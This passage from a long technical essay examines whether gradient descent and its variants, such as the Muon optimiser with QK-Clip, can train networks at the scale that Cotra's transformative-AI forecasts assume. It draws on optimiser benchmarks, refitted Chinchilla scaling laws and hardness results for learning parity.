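3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, and do this ten times. The first eight rounds use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, and the last two use 2, −1.5 and 0.5.
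4. Multiply X by 0.18 times the square root of n or m, whichever is larger.
5. Shrink the weights slightly (weight decay) and subtract η times X.

The third step, called Newton–Schulz iteration, brings the singular values close to 1 without calculating them. A value of 0.01 rises to 0.034, 0.118, 0.40 and 1.09 in the first four rounds and then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1. The last two rounds bring it to 1.006 and 1.000.

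The fourth step makes Muon's changes about as large as Adam's. After the iteration, the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have a typical size of 1/64. Multiplying them by 64 and by 0.18 gives 0.18, so developers can reuse learning rates they chose for AdamW. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), the Moonlight and Kimi K2 models use 0.2 instead of 0.18. *AdaMuon* (2025) explains that when developers scaled Muon up, the weights could also grow too large for the 16-bit number format used in training, and that weight decay solves this problem.

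### Muon in frontier-scale runs

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. When the team trained a smaller model, with 53 billion parameters, using plain Muon, attention scores quickly passed 1,000 (Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimi K2*). Scores that large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence, and the team saw this problem more often with Muon than with AdamW.

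For K2 itself, the team added a rule called QK-Clip and named the combination MuonClip. After each step, the rule checks the highest score in every attention head and, if it is above 100, scales down the weights that produce the queries and keys. For a score of 400, it would halve both sets of weights, bringing the score back to 100. K2's highest scores stayed at this cap early in training and fell below it after about 30% of the steps. The team says that training on 15.5 trillion tokens produced no loss spike, and it published the unsmoothed loss curve for all but the very beginning of training.

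Later models have kept Muon with some changes. DeepSeek-V4 uses it for most of the network and keeps AdamW for a few parts, including the embedding table (which turns tokens into lists of numbers) and the output layer. It normalises queries and keys, so it doesn't need QK-Clip. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon to each attention head's query and key weights separately, which worked better than treating all heads as one matrix. For the embeddings and output layer, it replaces Adam with momentum and a rebalancing step, which needs less memory.

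Developers have not agreed on which optimizer to use for the router. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next trains its router with AdamW, because Muon made the router unstable early in training and brought no significant gain later. In the paper's own large-model experiment, however, spikes occurred only when AdamW trained the router and Muon trained the rest, so it is not yet clear which choice is safer.

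### How much computation better optimisers save

Many papers claim that new optimisers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW runs in these comparisons were poorly tuned. They found that changing only the learning rate in the widely used GPT-3 recipe could double AdamW's speed on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimisers.

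They then compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW, and tuned each one separately. They measured speed-up by dividing the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss by the number the other optimiser used. An optimiser that needs 10 billion tokens where AdamW needs 14 billion has a speed-up of 1.4.

| Parameters | Result of the best optimisers against AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | Up to 1.4 times as fast |
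| 300 and 520 million | About 1.3 times as fast |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times as fast |
| 7 billion (extrapolated, Muon only) | Slightly higher loss than AdamW |

At the smaller model sizes, all of the fastest methods treated weights as matrices. Muon did best with up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but two other matrix methods, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times. At 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon had a slightly lower loss than the one trained with AdamW but did not score higher on standard tests of language ability, averaging 66.98% compared with 67.15%.

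Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, got a different ranking, with two relatives of Adam ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. That explanation is consistent with the two-by-two example, because a small batch leaves more noise in the weak directions, and Muon amplifies that noise.

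Muon's popularity in trillion-parameter models is hard to reconcile with the prediction that its speed-up disappears at 7 billion parameters. That prediction is weak, since it extrapolates from 16 runs with at most 1.2 billion parameters. The Kimi Team cites its earlier Moonlight experiments, in which Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same computation. Those experiments used only the usual amount of data per parameter, and companies rarely train a full-size model twice to compare optimisers. Muon's advantage at the largest sizes is therefore uncertain, but its use there shows that it can train such models.

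Counting tokens also leaves out how much compute each step takes. The blog post *Gram Newton-Schulz* warns that Muon's extra work per step grows quickly with model size, while Wen and colleagues cite evidence that good implementations keep it below 10%. Both can be true because the extra work's share of a step depends on matrix size and batch size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a batch of 4 million tokens, ten rounds of the Newton-Schulz iteration take about 1% as much arithmetic as the rest of the training step. Doubling both dimensions of the matrix doubles that share, unless the batch grows too.

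In these experiments, training loss and loss on new text followed roughly the same trend under every optimiser. This eases the worry that two optimisers could reach the same training loss but generalise differently, but the evidence covers only text prediction in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

### Whether these are still simple variants of SGD

Like Adam, Muon fits Cotra's phrase because it takes short steps based only on batch gradients. It would not get the stalled ReLU unit learning again either. QK-Clip is less like SGD because it changes weights in response to a measurement other than the loss, but it only limits their growth and does not search for better settings.

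The optimiser has therefore changed little since 2020 in ways that matter for Cotra's argument. A speed-up of 1.1 to 1.4 times is tiny next to the factor of 1,000 between her horizon ranges. Much of the work of keeping large runs stable has gone into changing the network, for example by normalising queries and capping values. The two to five years of design time in Cotra's hypothetical project allow time for such repairs. Her assumption requires that designers keep finding them as networks grow, because one year's training recipe may well fail at the next scale.

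Nobody outside the companies that train large models can say what share of their large runs fail or restart. Public reports are a poor guide because companies write them about models they finished, and the reports also omit basic facts. For example, no report states which optimiser trains the routers in DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* infers that it is Muon. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about training than the developers of those models do.

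Restarts alone would not change a forecast much. A company that wastes half of its computation on failed runs pays twice as much for a finished model, and it would have to waste 90% to pay ten times as much. Cotra's more serious worry is a run that no restart or redesign could save. A company that had such a failure would have commercial reasons to keep it quiet, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

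## What scaling results show, and what they leave open

Companies rarely publish their failed runs, but researchers have published the losses of many smaller models of different sizes. If gradient descent broke down as networks grew, these losses would stop falling or would be higher than the trend in smaller networks would suggest.

### Three sources of excess loss

Even a perfect predictor of text has a loss above zero, and a trained network has a higher loss for three reasons. It may have too few parameters to represent the perfect predictor, and its training data may not determine which of many possible predictors is right. Training may also miss the network's best setting, which is called optimisation error.

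Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted the losses with the formula that the Direct Approach later used:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

As before, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss of the perfect predictor. In the derivation, A/Nᵅ is the amount by which the loss at the best setting of a network with N parameters exceeds E. B/Dᵝ is the further loss from limited data and limited training steps. The fit cannot separate these two effects because each model was trained on its text about once, so more text also meant more steps.

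The formula therefore has no separate term for optimisation error. Any error that shrinks with longer training is counted in B/Dᵝ, and any that persists raises the fitted A or E, where it looks like a limit of the network or of the text.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
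|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original constants were inaccurate because the optimiser that fitted them stopped too early, even though it had only five parameters to fit. It stopped early because the program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The resulting formula implied an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

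### A prediction for a tenfold larger network

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the formula's output for Chinchilla and for a network ten times as large.

| Parameters and tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
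| 700 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.875 | 1.929 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 |

With the corrected constants, the larger network lowers the loss by 0.045 on the same text and by 0.088 on ten times as much text, which takes a hundred times the computation. The larger reduction raises the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from 13.9% to 15.2%. A perfect predictor would reach 16.2%, so the gain is over half of the possible improvement. But the two sets of constants give losses for the last row that differ by 0.08, almost as much as the whole improvement.

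### What failing optimisation would look like

A larger network can copy a smaller one, so its lowest possible training loss is never higher than the smaller one's. If larger networks trained on the same data levelled off well above E, or had a higher training loss than smaller ones, training would be failing to find settings that we know exist, as it did in the plain 56-layer image classifier described earlier. If the loss rose only on new text while the training loss kept falling, the cause would be overfitting.

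Most published fits for language models show the loss continuing to fall as predicted. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which documents a model in the open Delphi series, describes the best public test. Before the result was known, the Marin team published a forecast for its largest run, which had 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which was based on models trained with 300 times less computation. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a similar prediction from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The pattern also appears outside text. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that five particle-physics models, trained with up to 113 times the computation of any run in the fit, all came within 0.66% of their predicted losses.

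Some apparent flattening comes from fitting a formula that leaves out E, the floor on the loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a formula without a floor to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Its prediction for the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model was 0.5 too low, and somebody who trusted that prediction might conclude that the larger model had failed to train. Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% on one version of the training text, and from 22% to 10% on another.

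Poor or repeated data can have a similar effect. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that the usual scaling law, fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, predicted better performance than models with up to 7 billion achieved. A formula that accounts for data quality and repetition predicted their performance accurately, so the shortfall can be explained without assuming that gradient descent failed to find good settings.

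In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of larger networks doing worse. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, which the models could train on repeatedly. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss on new text than one with 600 million, because it overfitted. Raising weight decay to about 30 times its usual strength fixed the overfitting, and the loss then fell steadily with size, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large network.

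A few of the larger models in the data from Hoffmann and colleagues had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. The five worst were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main fit and could not explain the high losses. Training may have stopped long before these networks could make use of their size. This is a reason for caution about very short training runs, but there is no sign of the same problem in large networks trained on enough data.

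The formula is an approximation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula has no theoretical basis and fits worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the formula already fits well, but that adding an interaction between model size and data cuts the error for larger models by about two thirds on one large collection of runs. The interaction matters more when data is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows that the penalty for having less data grows with network size, whereas the formula makes it the same at every size.

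These disagreements are about how fast the loss falls, and none of these fits suggests that it stops falling. They matter for a forecast because the extrapolation is so long. Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP is 100 million times the computation of Delphi's largest run, and today's fits would not show a failure that begins somewhere between the two.

### How a smooth curve can hide missed settings

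If gradient descent always wasted half of a network's parameters, the size term would become A/(N/2)ᵅ, which is 1.27 × A/Nᵅ with the corrected exponent. The losses would still fall along a smooth curve with the same exponent, and a fit would return a larger A. A smooth curve therefore shows that the search does not get abruptly worse with size, but the search could still be equally poor at every size.

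*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, reported smooth power laws that became the first widely used scaling laws for language models. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and treated losses partway through long runs as the results of shorter ones. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a run does best when its learning rate comes down by the end, so these losses were higher than necessary. The smooth curves did not reveal this error, which made training on less text look worse than it was and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 3.2 times as many of each. Developers spent roughly two years training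 very large models on too little text.

Different optimisers also produce parallel curves. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports an exponent of about 0.05 for computation with AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon, but both versions of Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with the same computation. The AdamW curve was just as regular as the others, even though the same computation could have found better settings.

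Optimisation error can even change the exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) simulated networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights. This makes the loss bowl-shaped, with no bad minima. On data with roughly the statistics of text, 2,000 steps of gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.12 for network size, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.18. Solving directly for the best weights gave 0.31. At these exponents, a tenfold larger network would cut the loss by about 24% with gradient descent and 51% with the direct solution. Gradient descent did worse because 2,000 steps were too few to fit the weaker patterns in the data. It is not known whether anything similar happens in large language models, but the parallel curves of AdamW and Muon suggest that the effect there is small.

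We can't tell from the fitted constants how much optimisation error is left. E should depend only on the text, so models trained on the same text with different optimisers should give the same value. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted each optimiser separately and got 2.11 for AdamW, 1.90 for Muon and 1.80 for a related method called Scion. Wen and colleagues got the opposite order on their own data, with 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon. Each gap is about as large as the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation in the example above, or larger. Volkova and colleagues explain that a change in one constant can be offset by changes in the others, so very different combinations fit the same runs almost equally well.

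A more direct test is to use a much stronger optimiser and see how low the loss goes. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues did this in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), using the Gauss-Newton method, which takes account of curvature across the whole network but requires far too much computation for ordinary training. With very large batches, it reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, while Soap, one of the strongest practical optimisers, took 292. But the experiment measured how quickly each method reached a loss that ordinary optimisers also reach. It did not find a much better region that ordinary optimisers had missed, and the models had at most 150 million parameters.

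### Small models that match older, larger ones

If a small network today can do what only a large one could do a few years ago, small networks may have had capable settings all along. An early example was Chinchilla, which used about as much computation as DeepMind's Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Under the corrected formula, Gopher's loss is 2.00 after its 300 billion tokens, but would have been 1.94 if it had trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. Gopher's network therefore had better settings than the ones training found. Training needed more data and more steps to reach them, which is a different problem from getting stuck.

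Later gains were much larger. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. At the time, a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing. In 2024 Microsoft reported 69% for phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. That matched Google's PaLM, which is over 140 times as large and took about 30 times as much computation to train. Both small models are transformers of similar size, so most of the 43-point gain probably came from how Microsoft trained its model.

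Data explain much of that gain. Microsoft trained phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as GPT-3, using heavily filtered web text and text written by other language models. If both models had trained on the same kind of text as Chinchilla, the formula would give a loss of about 2.10 for phi-3-mini and 1.95 for PaLM, so phi-3-mini should be clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. It probably matches PaLM on the exam because its training concentrated on the knowledge and reasoning that exams test. In 2020 developers had given gradient descent a different loss to minimise, so it did not fail by missing such a setting.

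Distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another, gives a cleaner comparison because the network can stay the same. Kim and colleagues' best directly trained model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57 on new text. They then trained eight such models, averaged their predictions, and used the combination to generate more text. A new 300-million-parameter model, trained on this text and the original 200 million tokens, reached 3.36, below the 3.43 they had estimated for an infinitely large network trained directly. Text from a single model of the same size also lowered the loss, to about 3.43.

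The small network thus had a much better setting that direct training missed even after careful tuning, and finding it took no new human text. Optimisation error explains only part of the gap, however, because overfitting had limited direct training. Many settings fit the original tokens well, and the combined models led to a better one.

Distillation can also beat reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the steps behind successful attempts more likely. Alibaba's 2025 report on its Qwen3 models compares the two on the same 8-billion-parameter network. Reinforcement learning raised the network's score on a mathematics competition to 67.6%, while distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the chip time. Both methods used gradient descent to update the weights, but the larger model's outputs provided much more information at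 each step.

A redesigned network has different settings to choose from, so an improvement from changing the architecture does not show that earlier training missed better settings. Volkova and colleagues find that changing the architecture acts roughly like changing the number of parameters, and changing the optimiser roughly like changing the amount of data. Released models usually differ in all four, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed.

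These results are encouraging for Cotra's question because they suggest that a network may need far fewer parameters for a given ability than early training implied. However, distillation usually requires someone to have trained a more capable model first, so it usually can't produce an ability that no model has yet.

### From loss to ability

To forecast transformative AI, we need to know what a model can do at a given loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with the same loss on new text had about the same ability on other tasks, however they were trained. But those models were small and learned from closely related text, and phi-3-mini's exam results suggest that the relationship between loss and ability changes with the training data.

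Ability can also rise abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 95% per step it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. Marin found the early part of this pattern in Delphi. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, scores on several standard tests stayed near chance even as the models gave the right answers steadily higher probabilities.

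Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, have shown a jump of this kind. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had since corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. Errors on that scale could have lowered the early scores considerably, but they cannot account for most of the rise.

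The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so it depends less on any single test. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, in December 2024. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for the model of that name in September 2026. The index therefore rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by about 25 in the next 21, with no sign that training had reached a limit by late 2026.

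### How much credit gradient descent deserves

These scores measure whole systems, and some of the gains did not come from better parameter settings. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If it can recognise the right answer, the extra computation at the time of use turns a poor score into a nearly perfect one without changing any parameters. The surrounding software can also matter a great deal. On the puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one setup and 99.9% with another on the same day.

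Tool use also makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. In Epoch AI's 2025 tests on FrontierMath, models could write and run Python programs, which did some of the calculation for them. No published comparison shows how much of the rise to 97.6% would remain without tools and with inference computation held at its 2025 level.

Still, extra attempts and tools help only a network that is already fairly capable. If the chance of success is one in a million, 100 attempts raise it to only one in 10,000. A program is useful only if the model can choose the right calculation. Gradient descent found the settings that give the network these abilities, so the gains from extra attempts and tools are partly due to gradient descent too.

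Reinforcement learning is a different kind of complication because it changes the parameters, and does so by gradient descent. Its successes support Cotra's broad assumption that simple variants of SGD can find capable settings. They don't test the scaling law for text, which predicts how well a model continues human writing and has no term for practice on problems with checkable answers. The faster rise in the Epoch index coincides with the spread of such practice and of longer reasoning, so it would be a mistake to credit all of the acceleration to larger networks.

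### LeCun's and Marcus's objections

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy (2026) reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world. He thinks machines should learn from sources such as video to predict what will happen next in abstract terms, and use those predictions to plan. The systems he proposes are also neural networks trained by gradient descent, so he objects to the data and the loss. His objection would still apply even if a language model reached the lowest possible loss on text.

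The best reply to LeCun is that models have learned more from text than his argument suggests, and that current models also train on images and on problems with checkable answers. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that some critics of Cotra expected a new paradigm to overturn her trends, but by 2026 none had appeared and the scaling laws had mostly held. A model might also transform the economy through research and software while remaining clumsy in the physical world. This reply does not refute LeCun's claim about human-level intelligence as a whole, since FrontierMath does not test handling objects or predicting physical events.

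Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data. In the late 1990s he trained a network to copy even binary numbers, and it failed on odd ones. Even binary numbers end in 0, and the gradient for each weight includes that weight's input as a factor, so the weights from the last digit never changed during training. A larger network of the same kind would have failed too.

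Adding odd numbers to the training data solves the problem, and the usual reply to Marcus is that a model can learn most useful tasks from enough varied data. The FrontierMath results strengthen this reply, because the problems are unpublished and hard enough that a model cannot just repeat answers from its training data. The problems may still require methods common in that data, though, so the results do not settle how well a model handles problems unlike any it was trained on.

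Marcus had not changed his mind by September 2026, when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, according to *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026). In a 2025 essay he also argued that models which run code support his view that neural networks need help from symbolic programs. He has a point, since a Python program is a symbolic program. But the network learned through gradient descent when to write a program and what to put in it, and Cotra's definition of transformative AI allows the network to use tools.

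## Tasks a network can represent but gradient descent fails to learn

Marcus's network failed on odd numbers because its training data contained none. Gradient descent can also fail when the data fully determine the right answer. The standard example is parity, in which a string of zeros and ones is labeled odd or even by the number of ones in certain hidden positions. If the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, the string 10110 is odd, because those positions contain three ones. The learner sees random strings with their labels and has to label new strings.

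A very small network can compute the parity. For three hidden positions, it needs three ReLU units, each with a weight of 1 on the hidden positions and 0 on the others, and with biases of 0, −1 and −2. If a string has s ones in the hidden positions, the units output s, s − 1 and s − 2, with negative values replaced by zero. Adding these outputs with weights 1, −2 and 2 gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the result is 1 exactly when s is odd. Each additional hidden position requires one more unit, so 50 units are enough for any parity of 50 bits.

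### Why the slopes hardly depend on the hidden positions

In the parity task, every wrong guess about the hidden positions predicts the label no better than a coin flip, even if the guess is nearly correct. Suppose the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, and a learner guesses the first, third and fifth. The guess gives the right label exactly when the fourth and fifth bits are equal, which happens half the time.

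Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed that the slopes of the loss have almost the same defect. The label y is 1 for even and −1 for odd, p is the network's output, and p′ is the slope of p with respect to some parameter. If the loss is the average of ½(p − y)² over all strings, its slope is the average of pp′ minus the average of yp′. Only the second average depends on the hidden positions, and it measures how strongly the label correlates with p′.

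Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and no function can correlate strongly with many of them. The squared correlations of p′ with all 2ᵈ parities of d bits add up to the average of p′², so the expected squared correlation with a randomly chosen parity is that average divided by 2ᵈ. With 50 bits, 2ᵈ is about 10¹⁵, so the part of the slope that depends on the hidden positions is typically about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the size of p′. A random batch of B strings adds noise of roughly 1/√B times the size of p′, so the batch would need about 10¹⁵ strings to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

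The calculation applies to every parameter of every network, so making the network wider or deeper does not help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and ten units per bit, which is more than enough to represent any parity. Learning slowed as they added bits, and at around 30 bits accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train. They attribute this to uninformative slopes, not to bad local minima. The difficulty also depends on the positions of the relevant bits being hidden. A suitable recurrent network can learn a parity that always covers all the bits.

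### The statistical-query limit

Michael Kearns had already proved a more general result in the 1990s. It covers statistical-query algorithms, which can query only averages over the data, such as how often the first bit matches the label. Each answer may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a statistical-query algorithm that can learn every parity needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers.

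The reason is again that the squared correlations have a fixed sum. With a tolerance of 0.1, one query can detect at most 1/0.1² = 100 candidate parities, because the others have correlations too small to tell from zero. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how many candidates there are.

| What the learner knows | Candidate parities | Queries needed at a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
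| 3 of the 50 bits matter | 19,600 | About 200 |
| Some unknown subset of the 50 bits matters | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | About 10¹³ |

The gradient of the loss is also an average over the data, and rounding errors limit its precision, so Kearns's result covers gradient descent on the full dataset. Furman and colleagues note that Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues later extended such results to SGD, provided the batches are large enough relative to the precision of the gradients.

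Without such conditions, the limit is less certain. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 result does not prove that SGD cannot learn parity, because the gradients on individual strings contain enough information to reconstruct the hidden positions. Researchers have designed a network on which SGD learns parity. According to *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), its architecture is extremely unnatural and makes SGD carry out an ordinary computer program. The same paper calls the link between statistical-query bounds and practical algorithms "merely a heuristic". The heuristic has still agreed well with experiments on networks that people actually train.

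The program is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. Each string gives one equation. If 10110 is labelled odd, for example, then an odd number of the positions one, three and four are hidden. Slightly more than 50 strings usually give enough equations to identify every hidden position among 50, and solving them takes on the order of 50³ = 125,000 operations. The data therefore contain the answer, and Gaussian elimination can find it almost instantly, but gradient descent makes no progress.

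Elimination fails when a few of the labels are wrong. Gradient descent also fails on this noisy version of parity, but no other known method learns it efficiently either. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm takes nearly exponential time.

Furman and colleagues use parity to argue that an explanation of successful training can't apply to every target a network can represent. Ordinary networks can represent parities, but gradient descent fails to learn them, so such an explanation would wrongly imply that training succeeds on parity. Practical targets must therefore have some property that makes them easier to learn.

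### Hidden progress before sudden success

One such property is that few inputs matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. They used 15 main designs, several loss functions and starting distributions, and batches of 1 to 1,024 strings. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which a fifth or more of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. They also trained on strings of 50 bits with three hidden positions. In most runs, the error stayed close to 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

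The gradient at the start of training shows how this is possible. Suppose a ReLU unit has 51 inputs, written as 1 and −1, and all its weights are 1. If four positions are hidden, the slopes for their weights are about 0.0011 in size, and the slopes for the other 47 are about 0.00007. The unit switches on when most inputs are 1, so it acts as a majority vote. For a hidden position, the slope measures how strongly this vote correlates with the parity of the other three hidden bits. For any other position, it measures the correlation with a parity of five bits, and a majority vote correlates less with larger parities.

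A single batch would need several million strings to make this difference clear, but training can also build it up over many small steps. The signal shrinks quickly as the number of hidden positions grows. With 26, the slopes for the hidden weights would be only about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Barak and colleagues tested whether the networks were finding the answer by chance. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million runs none finished much sooner than the typical run. Runs with the same starting weights but different batches took similar amounts of time. The largest change in any weight also grew steadily while the error stayed flat. Barak and colleagues conclude that training was making continual progress that did not show in the loss or accuracy. The progress was slow, though, and on longer strings the number of steps grew faster than the trend on short strings.

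A flat loss is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that training is stuck (the first of Cotra's two worries) and not just slow. For most of the training time in these parity runs, the loss looked the same as it would in a run that would never succeed. Someone who stopped after a long plateau could wrongly conclude that gradient descent cannot do the task.

Hidden progress may also explain grokking, the delayed success on new data described earlier. Barak and colleagues reproduced grokking by training repeatedly on a limited set of strings, with weight decay. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had found hidden progress in transformers learning arithmetic. The training loss is already low during the delay, so it doesn't signal the coming improvement either. If the same explanation applies to the transformer that learned division modulo 97, that network was slowly learning a general method throughout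 the delay.

### Staircases and leaps

A task that depends on many inputs can still be easy if it has useful parts. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four bits out of d, again written as 1 and −1:

Parity: z₁z₂z₃z₄

Staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

SGD learns the staircase in about d steps but takes about d³ to learn the parity, even though the staircase includes the parity as its last term. In the staircase, z₁ correlates with the target by itself, so SGD can find it before finding the other bits. Once the network has a unit that responds to z₁, SGD has to find only one new bit to learn z₁z₂, and one more for each later term. When the target is the parity alone, SGD has to find all four bits together. For d = 100, that is roughly a million steps for the parity compared with a hundred for the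 staircase, ignoring constant factors.

Abbe and colleagues measure this with the leap of a target, which is the largest number of new bits any term adds when the terms are put in the order that makes learning easiest. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the parity. They conjecture that ordinary networks need about d^(leap − 1) steps, with a minimum of about d, if each step uses one new example. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on a restricted class of targets with normally distributed inputs.

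They also simulated training on a target that depends on 14 of 100 bits and whose four terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits. By their formula, learning a parity of ten bits out of 100 takes about 10¹⁸ steps, but adding a single intermediate term for five of those bits to the target reduces this to about 10⁸.

Language has a similar structure. A model can learn which words are common, then which words go together, then grammar and facts, and each step lowers its loss before it has learned the next. This may be the property that Furman and colleagues say practical targets must have. But the leap applies only to simple functions of independent inputs, so nobody can calculate it for language, let alone for scientific research.

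When the target offers no useful intermediate steps to learn from, designers can add them to the training signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label for each set was the parity of the slopes. Training on this label alone worked for sets of one or two images but failed for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the network also received each line's slope as a label, it learned the task within 2,500 steps.

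### Why a transformer failed at multiplication

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in multiplying two four-digit numbers. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 problems, with the digits reversed so that the model produced the units first. Some models were trained only on problems and answers, while others were also given written working at first. For 12 × 34, the working would list 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After every pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of working, until these models also had to give the answer directly.

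| Training signal | Network | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2 layers, 4 attention heads | About 1% |
| Answers only | 12 layers, 8 attention heads | About 1% |
| Written working, gradually removed | 2 layers, 4 attention heads | 100% |
| Answers and running sums | 2 layers | 99% |

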